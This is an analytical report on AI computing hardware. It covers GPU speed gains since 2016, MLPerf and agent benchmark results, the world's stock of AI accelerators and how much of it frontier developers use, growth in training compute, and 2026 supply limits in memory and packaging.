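In 2016 Nvidia's best GPU, the P100, performed around 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about 700 times as many. Roughly a factor of six came with the V100 in 2017, the first GPU with matrix units, which reached 120 trillion. The remaining factor of about 120 came between the V100 and the B300. By Nvidia's counts, the V100 has 21 billion transistors and the B300 has 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon each about as large as the V100.

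| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|
| First matrix units | about 6 |
| Smaller transistors | about 5 |
| A second piece of silicon | about 2 |
| More 16-bit arithmetic per transistor | about 1.9 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | about 6 |

The first factor includes some other changes between the P100 and the V100, and the fourth is what remains after the others are accounted for. Still, smaller transistors alone would have made the chip only about five times as fast. Part of the fourth factor came from changes that left other users worse off. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs, which matters for scientific simulations, peaked with the H100 and has fallen since, evidently because Nvidia gave some of the chip space for 64-bit arithmetic to AI.

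Rated power rose too, from 300 watts for the V100 to 1,100 for the B300. 16-bit operations per watt grew about fivefold between the two chips, or 23 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues report growth of 55 per cent a year for Nvidia's top GPU of each year since 2007, but that period includes the introduction of both 16-bit circuits and matrix units. Heffernan cites a study of AI supercomputers that found growth of 34 per cent a year.

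Memory has improved much more slowly. Nvidia's switch to HBM in 2016 more than doubled the bandwidth of its best data-centre GPU, from 333 to 732 billion bytes a second. Over the whole period, however, the ratio of computing speed to bandwidth rose by about a third each year. Bandwidth per dollar took nine years to double. For a chatbot that spends most of its time fetching weights, this trend matters more than any of the trends in speed.

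### The accelerator wall

Most of the factors in that table look like things designers can do only once. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff made a general version of this argument in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), using a model built from the data sheets of thousands of chips. A specialised chip is fast because its designers arrange a given number of transistors to suit one problem. The first such chip gets a big gain, as Google's first TPU did. But a fixed problem has only so many good arrangements, and once designers have found them, further gains have to come from more transistors. So as transistors stop shrinking, specialised chips should stop improving too.

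Heat also limits how much of a chip can run at once. According to *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), a chip made with a 5-nanometre process could hold 100 billion transistors but would have to leave some of them idle. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon".

The forecast of 100 billion transistors per die was good, since each of the B300's two dies has about 104 billion. Each die is barely faster than an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, much as predicted. Chips now use 4-bit numbers, so shortening numbers further would also gain little.

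Competing designs have also converged in speed. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits, because AMD's had no matrix units yet. By 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues report, AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. This suggests that the gains from specialisation are limited, since Nvidia had far more money for research and should otherwise have been able to stay ahead in raw speed.

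But speed per dollar was still rising quickly at the end of 2025, because Nvidia found gains that Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument leaves out. It put two pieces of silicon in one package, raised the power and linked more packages together. These methods can continue for some time, but they require more spending on silicon and a larger supply of power. The launch price of Nvidia's top GPU rose by 23 per cent a year between 2007 and 2025.

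The problem that chips are designed for can also change, which creates a new chance to specialise. OpenAI designed an inference chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom in roughly nine months. The newsletter The Signal (2026) reports that the chip does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell and costs about the same per token as Nvidia's Rubin, according to both OpenAI's own numbers and SemiAnalysis's laboratory checks. Matching the market leader on a first attempt is impressive, but it fits the argument that gains from specialisation hit a wall, because newcomers can quickly make the one-off gain and are then level with everyone else.

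### MLPerf's rules

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the main attempt to measure what chips achieve with real programs. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that the training tests measure how fast a system trains a model to a set level of quality. The inference tests measure how much output a system produces with a given model and accuracy. In the "closed" division, all participants have to use the same model, so differences in results come from the chips, their number and their software.

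A company may use 4-bit arithmetic, but the quality targets limit how much accuracy it can lose by doing so. In the test with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, a system must keep 99 per cent of the model's 16-bit accuracy.

Companies run the MLPerf tests on their own machines and submit the results. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the suite as open-source and peer-reviewed. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks employees of Nvidia, AMD and Dell for creating some of the tests. Competitors therefore check each other and have good reasons to catch cheating, but they also choose the tests.

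### Training results

In the November 2025 round, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, to the target in 18.8 minutes. NVIDIA (2025) says this was three times as fast as its earlier result with the same number of Hopper GPUs. With 5,120 GPUs the time fell to 10 minutes, so doubling the number of chips made training 1.9 times as fast. The targets are set so that each test covers only a small part of a full training run, which takes weeks or months for a model of this size.

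Speed per Blackwell GPU rose 42 per cent from the previous round to that one. NVIDIA attributes the increase to both 4-bit training and better software. Data sheets list Blackwell chips as at least twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so the practical gain was less than half the advertised one.

MLCommons compares each round with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that two generative AI tests improved faster than this. But training time also depends on how many chips a company uses, so a record time does not necessarily mean that the chips themselves are faster.

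MLCommons' June 2026 round drew 95 systems from 24 organisations, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency. MLCommons (2026) added two tests, and in the test with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, 8,192 of Nvidia's GB300s finished in 2.02 minutes. In the most useful comparison, which was on a smaller scale, AMD's MI355X came within 5 to 6 per cent of Nvidia's B200 on the main language-model tests. This is AMD's own summary, but it can be checked against the published results.

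AMD also entered systems of several linked servers in the MLPerf training benchmark for the first time (AMD, 2026). Its earlier results came from single servers, so they were a poor guide to training a large model. Companies that want to train on thousands of chips still have much less evidence about AMD's than about Nvidia's.

### Inference results

The same chips appear in many of the inference tests, so we can compare them directly. The table shows the throughput NVIDIA lists for the April 2026 round, divided by the number of GPUs. The GB300 and GB200 figures come from racks of 72 linked GPUs (four racks for the GB300 with DeepSeek-R1), and the B300 and B200 figures come from eight-GPU servers.

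| Tokens per second per GPU | GB300 | GB200 | B300 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,661 | 6,752 | 8,791 | 7,323 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 14,530 | 12,216 | 13,937 | 11,634 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 271 | 215 | 246 | not given |

The GB300 produced 19 to 28 per cent more output than the GB200, although its peak 4-bit speed is about 50 per cent higher. Racks had no consistent advantage over small servers. With DeepSeek-R1, GPUs produced slightly less in a rack than in a server. These tests measure total output, but linking 72 GPUs should help more when a model is too large for one server or when users want fast answers.

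Software had a larger effect than the choice between these chips. The April edition of NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* (2026) reports that new software alone raised the GB300's throughput by up to 2.7 times since the previous round. The September edition reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times, and that a Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack. All three figures are best cases, possibly from different tests, so they should not be multiplied together. But over a year, better software seems to have raised throughput for some customers about as much as a new generation of chips did. A chip's benchmark results at launch are therefore usually worse than its results a year later.

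Comparisons between companies are harder. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios in the April round, and that each emphasised the numbers that suited it. AMD did not enter the DeepSeek-R1 test. But nine of its partners, including Dell and Oracle, submitted results with its GPUs, and NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* puts their results within 4 per cent of AMD's, which is good evidence that customers can get the speeds AMD reports.

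Custom chips make up a large and growing part of the world's AI computing, but they are mostly missing from the MLPerf inference results. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show* lists only AMD, Nvidia and Intel as makers of the accelerators in the April round. Google last entered a TPU in the April 2025 inference results and has not submitted its seventh-generation chip. A company that uses its chips mainly in its own data centres has little reason to publish such results. But Google now sells TPUs to outsiders, who have to run their own tests or trust Google's numbers. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs therefore do well on the fourth test, while custom chips do badly.

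In November 2026 MLCommons published the first results of MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that shows how a system performs at different loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Vera Rubin. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got 32 a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. With five requests, the total fell to 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161 a second and nearly always saw the first within 0.2 seconds. By choosing which load to quote, a seller can therefore report 60 times the total throughput or five times the speed per user for the same system.

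### Chips for agents

Much of the demand now comes from agents, which keep a long record of their earlier steps. Older benchmarks represent this work poorly because they use separate requests of fixed length. SemiAnalysis has built AgentX to test agent workloads, and Artificial Analysis has built AA-AgentPerf. AA-AgentPerf replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

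Epoch AI instead calculates the answer from specifications. Its Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the index's workload comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier context, already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new tokens. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can handle at once, relative to a GB300.

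By this measure, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Its peak speed at 8 bits is only about 2.5 times as high. A simplified calculation shows how capacity can rise more than peak speed. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each long conversation takes up 10 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes. They cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, so the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, which leaves room for 12 conversations. Eight GB300s have 2,304 gigabytes and can keep the weights at 4 bits, in 500 gigabytes. That leaves room for 180 conversations, 15 times as many, with only about twice the memory.

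The result depends heavily on the model. If the model had a tenth as many weights, the H200s would have room for 102 conversations and the GB300s for 225, reducing the GB300s' advantage to a factor of about 2.2. Epoch AI's factor of 8 therefore applies to large models with long contexts, and overstates the gain for small models answering short questions.

Epoch AI also checked its calculation against measurements with Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. The GB300 achieved only about half the throughput that the index predicted. A shortfall is unsurprising because the index does not account for software quality or how efficiently a particular model runs. The ratios between chips would still be right if every chip fell short by half, but the H200 has been in use for longer, and its software may be better tuned. If the H200 reached 80 per cent of its predicted throughput, for example, the GB300's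 true advantage over it would be 5-fold.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports a much higher figure from AA-AgentPerf, a 20-fold gain per megawatt. Power use can't explain the difference, because a GB300 draws more electricity than an H200, so Epoch AI's 8-fold gain per chip would be only about 5-fold per watt. The benchmark's speed requirement is a more likely explanation. If an old chip can barely meet the minimum speed with a large model, it can serve very few agents, and almost any newer chip will look far better.

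The next generation's gain will probably be smaller. In Epoch AI's model, Rubin has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 for this kind of work. The GB300's large gain over Hopper came partly from 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB300 already has and so isn't new with Rubin.

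## How much AI computing capacity exists, who uses it, and how fast training runs have grown

By the end of 2025, buyers had received AI accelerators with the combined peak 8-bit speed of about 20 million H100s. The total grew partly because chips improved and partly because buyers spent far more on them each year. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use less than half of this capacity, and each training run uses only some of a developer's chips. World capacity, the developers' share of it and the size of the largest training runs have therefore grown at different rates.

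### The stock and the yearly additions

The installed stock of AI chips was over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, when Epoch AI published its database of chip sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Those chips need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI also estimated that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1). This is growth in new capacity, although Epoch AI's headline describes it as growth in total capacity.

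In October 2026 Epoch AI published a lower figure, finding that new capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023. The two results are consistent because a single trend line through 2022 to 2025 averages 2023's surge with the slower growth before and after it.

Adding up the January figures for each chip shows the change of pace:

| Quarter | Nvidia and Google (millions of H100-equivalents sold) | All suppliers counted |
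|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | no data |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | no data |
| Q4 2024 | 1.52 | 1.90 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.17 | 3.89 |

Nvidia's and Google's combined sales rose 5.9-fold during 2023 and 2.9-fold during 2024. They then doubled in the first nine months of 2025, equivalent to about 2.7-fold growth a year. The January data included about 1.1 million more of Amazon's Trainium2 chips than Amazon later reported. Removing them would lower the stock by roughly 4 per cent and hardly affect the growth rates.

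Developers can use the whole stock, since last year's chips still work. Its growth rate tends towards that of new capacity. Suppose that yearly sales, A, multiply by g each year. Last year's sales were then A/g and those of the year before A/g², so the stock is

A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g/(g − 1)

When sales grow 2.5-fold a year (g = 2.5), the stock settles at 1.67 times the latest year's sales and grows at the same rate as sales. After a surge, this takes a few years. At the end of 2025, the stock was only about 1.5 times that year's sales, because so few chips were left from before 2023, and it was growing faster than sales. The table continues from there with g fixed at 2.5, as an illustration and not a forecast.

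| Year | Sold in the year (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at the end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 2.9× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.6× |
| 2027 | 82 | 135 | 2.55× |
| 2028 | 205 | 339 | 2.52× |

This calculation ignores chips that wear out, which makes little difference because sales are growing so fast. If every chip lasts five years, the chips retired in a given year amount to 1 per cent of the capacity bought that year. Retirements would start to matter if growth slowed a lot.

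Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips alone had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. By that standard, the present pace is normal and 2023 was the exception.

### Why growth slowed after 2023

ChatGPT succeeded and the H100 arrived within months of each other. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI.

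The surge came mostly from higher spending. If each chip model is valued at the fixed price in Epoch AI's database, spending on Nvidia's and Google's chips grew 4.5-fold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023. Capacity per dollar grew 1.3-fold as buyers moved from the A100 to the H100. Multiplying the two gives the 5.9-fold rise in capacity.

Spending could not keep growing that fast. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You puts growth in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure at a fairly steady 70 per cent a year. Estimates of the yearly gain in price-performance run from about 1.3 to 1.5 times:

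1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2

1.7 × 1.5 = 2.6

The measured 2.5 is near the top of this range, but this isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI calculated the higher price-performance figure from the same chip sales. Capital expenditure also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, so if chips take a growing share of it, spending on chips grows by more than 70 per cent. Nvidia's total revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. If spending on chips grew at that rate, the lower price-performance figure would also give a growth factor of 2.6.

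If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing capacity each year, buyers would have to quadruple their spending annually to keep new capacity growing sixfold each year. AI capital expenditure was heading for an annual rate of nearly $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Two more years of quadrupling would take it to nearly $16 trillion a year.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could produce the same pattern, because speed per dollar improves mainly when a new generation arrives. With spending growing 70 per cent a year, capacity would grow 1.8-fold a year at the 6 per cent annual gain in speed per dollar seen before Blackwell, and 3.4-fold with the doubling that came with Blackwell.

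The latest data in the October estimate come from such a gap. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. It sold about $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the following quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. A Rubin GPU's peak 8-bit speed makes it worth nearly nine H100-equivalents, compared with about 2.5 for a GB300, so measured growth should pick up. Part of that increase will come from using 8-bit speed as the measure. With 16-bit numbers, a Rubin is only about four times as fast as an H100, so anyone who needs that precision will gain much less.

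Google's chips have already added to the recovery. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips grew by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to faster chips. These TPUs had over half the computing power that all suppliers combined had sold a year earlier. But deliveries of a single product can jump from one quarter to the next, so this is weak evidence about the trend.

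### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times in the year before November 2026, while the capacity to run agents, as measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, grew 4.6 times. Most of the difference probably comes from Blackwell chips replacing Hopper chips. A GB300 (Blackwell) equals 8 H200s (Hopper) on that index but has only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of one H200, so it provides 3.2 times as much agent capacity per unit of 8-bit speed.

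By the end of September 2025, Blackwell chips made up about a third of all the capacity sold. A simple approximation of the effect on the whole stock treats them all as GB300s and the rest as H200s, and assumes that every chip added over the next year is a GB300.

| | 8-bit capacity | Agent capacity |
|---|---|---|
| H200s at the start | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GB300s at the start | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| GB300s added | 1.60 | 5.12 |
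| Total at the end | 2.60 | 6.85 |
| Growth over the year | 2.6× | 4.0× |

This explains about 70 per cent of the gap between 2.6 and 4.6. Some of the remainder may come from the early Blackwells. They were mostly B200s, which have less memory than GB300s, so the real starting capacity for agents was lower than in the table and the growth was higher. TPUs and Trainium chips, which the example excludes, may also have contributed.

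Operators can do better or worse than the index implies. When long conversations fill a chip's high-bandwidth memory, an operator can move some of them to cheaper, slower memory and fetch them back later. Operators also send each request to a machine that already holds the earlier part of the conversation, according to SemiAnalysis. The number of agents a data centre can serve therefore depends on its network and software as well as its chips.

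As Rubins make up more of the stock of chips, 8-bit capacity may soon start growing faster than agent capacity, reversing the current order. A Rubin has about 3.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of a GB300 but only about 2.2 times its agent capacity. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

### Who uses the chips

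Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Ownership is a poor guide to who uses that computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

You estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. He describes these estimates as more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data work.

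Estimates of how much AI computing capacity is running, and of OpenAI's share of it, depend on how long a chip takes to go from sale to operation. If the delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it is two quarters, only about 12 million were running. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11 per cent of the total in the first case and 14 per cent in the second.

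There is little direct evidence on the delay between the sale of a chip and its installation. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it took weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers to a server maker, before the cloud company has anything to install. Technical problems can add to the delay. In early 2025, overheating in racks of GB200s reportedly held up many installations for months.

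Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) updated the estimates in September:

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
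| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |
| Total | 1.46 million | 6.14 million | | 4.2× |

The OpenAI figure is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year before. An installed H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a gigawatt of H100s is about 690,000 H100-equivalents. A GB200 uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in the same mix as Nvidia sold them. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two results agree closely, so this is one of the better estimates in the table.

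The figure for Anthropic is less reliable. It comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, yet by the memo's figures it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip by using TPUs and Trainium.

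The main uncertainty for Google and Meta is how each parent company divides its chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes the capacity used to run Gemini, Google's own model, for paying businesses. Meta uses large neural networks to choose posts and advertisements, and some analysts thought in mid-2025 that these took 50 to 60 per cent of its GPUs. Epoch AI assumes Meta's laboratory had between 33 and 80 per cent of the company's operating capacity, and says this range is rough.

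If chips take one quarter to install, the five developers' share of operating capacity rose from about 29 per cent at the end of 2024 to 38 per cent a year later. If they take two quarters, the share at the end of 2025 would be about 47 per cent, with the estimates for Google and Meta lowered to match. You's claim of "less than half" therefore holds in the newer data, but only narrowly with the longer delay.

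The rest of the world's capacity runs smaller developers' language models, openly available models such as DeepSeek's, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models for biology and robotics. Some of it runs frontier models. Microsoft, for example, serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, and counting those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 per cent.

### How much room is left

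OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the world's computing capacity. In You's illustration of how long this can last, two developers together have 20 per cent of that capacity and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five.

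He wrote this in May, before the October estimate. If the world's capacity grows 2.5 times a year, the two developers' share grows by 60 per cent a year, and they would need all of the world's capacity in about 3.4 years. All five developers, starting from 38 per cent, would reach that limit in about two years, at the end of 2027. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, because Google and Meta also need capacity for their advertising systems and cloud companies have other customers.

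There is little sign of a slowdown in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also expects its data-centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year from 2025, which is slower than before but still very fast.

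Anthropic has expanded partly by taking over computing capacity from a competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. This added a lot of capacity at once but didn't change the five developers' combined share, because SpaceXAI had previously used those chips.

Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's computing power, their own can grow only as fast as the total. Quadrupling it each year would then require total spending to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 annually, even with chips delivering more computing per dollar. Spending would start from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and You thinks it could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop, though. Even with flat spending, each year's purchases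 would add to the stock of chips, the chips would improve, and developers could keep finding better ways to use them.

### The largest training runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and Roldán, which found that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates growth by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from 4 to 6. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

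Colossus 1 had about 200,000 Hopper GPUs in early 2025. At 30 per cent of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, a cluster of that size would take 98 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). At roughly $100 million per 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would cost about $450 million in hardware time.

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, their utilisation and the length of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so the systems' total speed grew about 2.5 times a year. If training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, a factor of 1.6 to 2 a year is unexplained by the growth in system speed.

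Longer runs probably explain much of this remainder, but the calculation can't separate their effect from that of higher utilisation or of developers using a larger part of each system. The two growth rates also come from different samples, one of computers and one of models. The largest single sites have grown faster recently. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the other factors would need to contribute growth of only 1.5 times a year for training compute to grow 5 times a year.

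Longer runs are a limited source of growth in training compute. If runs became 1.6 times as long each year, their length would grow from three months to about a year in three years. By the time a year-long run finished, its chips would be a generation old, and competitors would have released models trained with newer methods. Utilisation also has a ceiling, so in the long run most of the growth has to come from more and faster chips.

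Developers can still enlarge a training run without buying chips, because the final run uses only a minority of their compute for research and development. Epoch AI found this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, when they listed their shares. OpenAI is much larger, but its position seems similar. It devoted about half of its computing spending to research and development in 2025, equivalent to around 900,000 H100s at the end of the year. At the same speed and utilisation as before, these could perform 8.4 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for 17 runs the size of Grok 4's. A developer could therefore make its largest run several times bigger within a year, but it would have to run fewer experiments.

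This reserve would not last long if the computing used in training runs grew fivefold a year, because spending on a single run would have to rise 3.3 to 3.8 times a year even after allowing for better price-performance. That spending would grow from $450 million in mid-2025 to more than $16 billion in mid-2028, about a third of what OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the trend has continued. Epoch AI has little data from after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers keep the weights and most technical details private. OpenAI's total computing power has grown about as fast as training runs did in the older trend, but that is indirect evidence, since the company could have used its new chips to serve customers or run experiments instead.

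The hardware for larger runs existed. In mid-2026 SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, even after renting out Colossus 1. Using all of them for 98 days, the calculated length of Grok 4's run, at the same utilisation would have produced a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives 2.5 × 10²⁷. Such a run would have taken nearly all of SpaceXAI's own capacity for more than three months, leaving almost nothing for its users.

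## Evidence on supply limits: memory, packaging, power and finance

Developers can keep adding computing power only if suppliers can make the chips and someone can house, power and pay for them. In 2026 both chip and memory makers reported a shortage. Supply may be growing fast but demand even faster, in which case developers pay more but still get much more computing power every year. Or supply may have stopped growing, which would leave developers to rely mostly on the chips they already have. Because prices rise in both cases, we need evidence on quantities, contracts and building times to tell which is happening.

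### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as a silicon wafer, which typically spends three months or more in TSMC's factory. A memory company separately makes the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A factory then mounts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers build the packages into racks, and a data-centre operator connects the racks to power and cooling.

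| Step | Time | Signs of scarcity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | Typically three months or more | Nvidia reserves capacity years ahead |
| HBM | Months to make; about three years for a new factory | Samsung's 2027 output of HBM4, the newest type, is sold out |
| Advanced packaging | Typically weeks | Nvidia is signing up additional suppliers |
| Server installation | About a month for Rubin at the largest clouds | Few |
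| Building and power | Roughly 17 to 29 months for the first part of a large Ohio campus | Nvidia guarantees the rent to get the campus built |

Installation is the only step that has clearly become faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest cloud providers now bring systems into production in half the time the previous generation took.

Packaging capacity is still scarce. In November Nvidia announced deals with SPIL, a packaging company, and with two makers of substrates, the layered boards that carry a finished package, which suggests its existing suppliers had little spare capacity. But packaging no longer looks like the tightest constraint on chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that packaging's share of chip component costs fell from 19 to 15 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory's rose from 52 to 63 per cent. These shares are only indirect evidence, because a component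 can be cheap and still limit production.

### Memory

The four designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) increased their spending on chip components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase to HBM. Through 2025, spending on HBM rose mainly because the designers bought more of it, since a B300 carries 288 gigabytes and an H200 carries 141.

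High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes off the same production lines as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and differs mainly in how it is assembled, according to Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD*. A wafer used for HBM therefore can't be used for ordinary DRAM. The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* reports that DRAM contract prices rose from $3.75 in January 2025 to $19.50 in November as wafers went to HBM.

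SemiAnalysis expects SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, to charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027 and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. At the midpoints of those ranges, 288 gigabytes would cost Nvidia about $7,300 and AMD or Google about $9,000. Broadcom makes an entire seventh-generation TPU, which has less memory, of an older type, for around $5,000.

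Samsung said in October 2026 that the memory shortage would get worse in 2027 and continue into 2028, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* points out that these companies have an interest in talking up their future profits.

Signed contracts are better evidence, because a buyer who expected a glut would wait. Samsung's long-term agreements cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity, and SK Hynix's cover more than half of what it plans for 2027 and 2028, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. By September, Micron, the third large maker, had contracts for more than 75 per cent of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead* (2026). Investors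 were less convinced, and in November Micron's shares stood about 42 per cent below their June record, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Just Raised Its Supply Commitments to $390 Billion, Mostly for Memory* (2026).

Estimates of the gap between memory supply and demand are poor. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites analysts who think supply will meet about 60 per cent of HBM demand at the end of 2027. He adds that makers would have to raise output by 12 per cent a year for two years to close the gap, and will probably manage 7.5 per cent. These claims can't describe the same gap, because two years of 12 per cent growth add up to 25 per cent, and going from 60 to 100 per cent of demand takes an increase of 67 per cent. The growth figures probably refer to memory in general. Customers also tend to order more than they need during a shortage, which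 inflates estimates of unmet demand.

Memory factories take years to build. Micron's new plant in Japan will ship its first chips in the second half of 2028, and a $13 billion SK Hynix plant will open in 2030. Memory makers have also been cautious about building. Samsung told investors in late 2025 that it would "minimize the risk of oversupply", according to PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028*. The same article cites a forecast that memory supply would grow by 23 per cent in 2026 and demand by 35 per cent.

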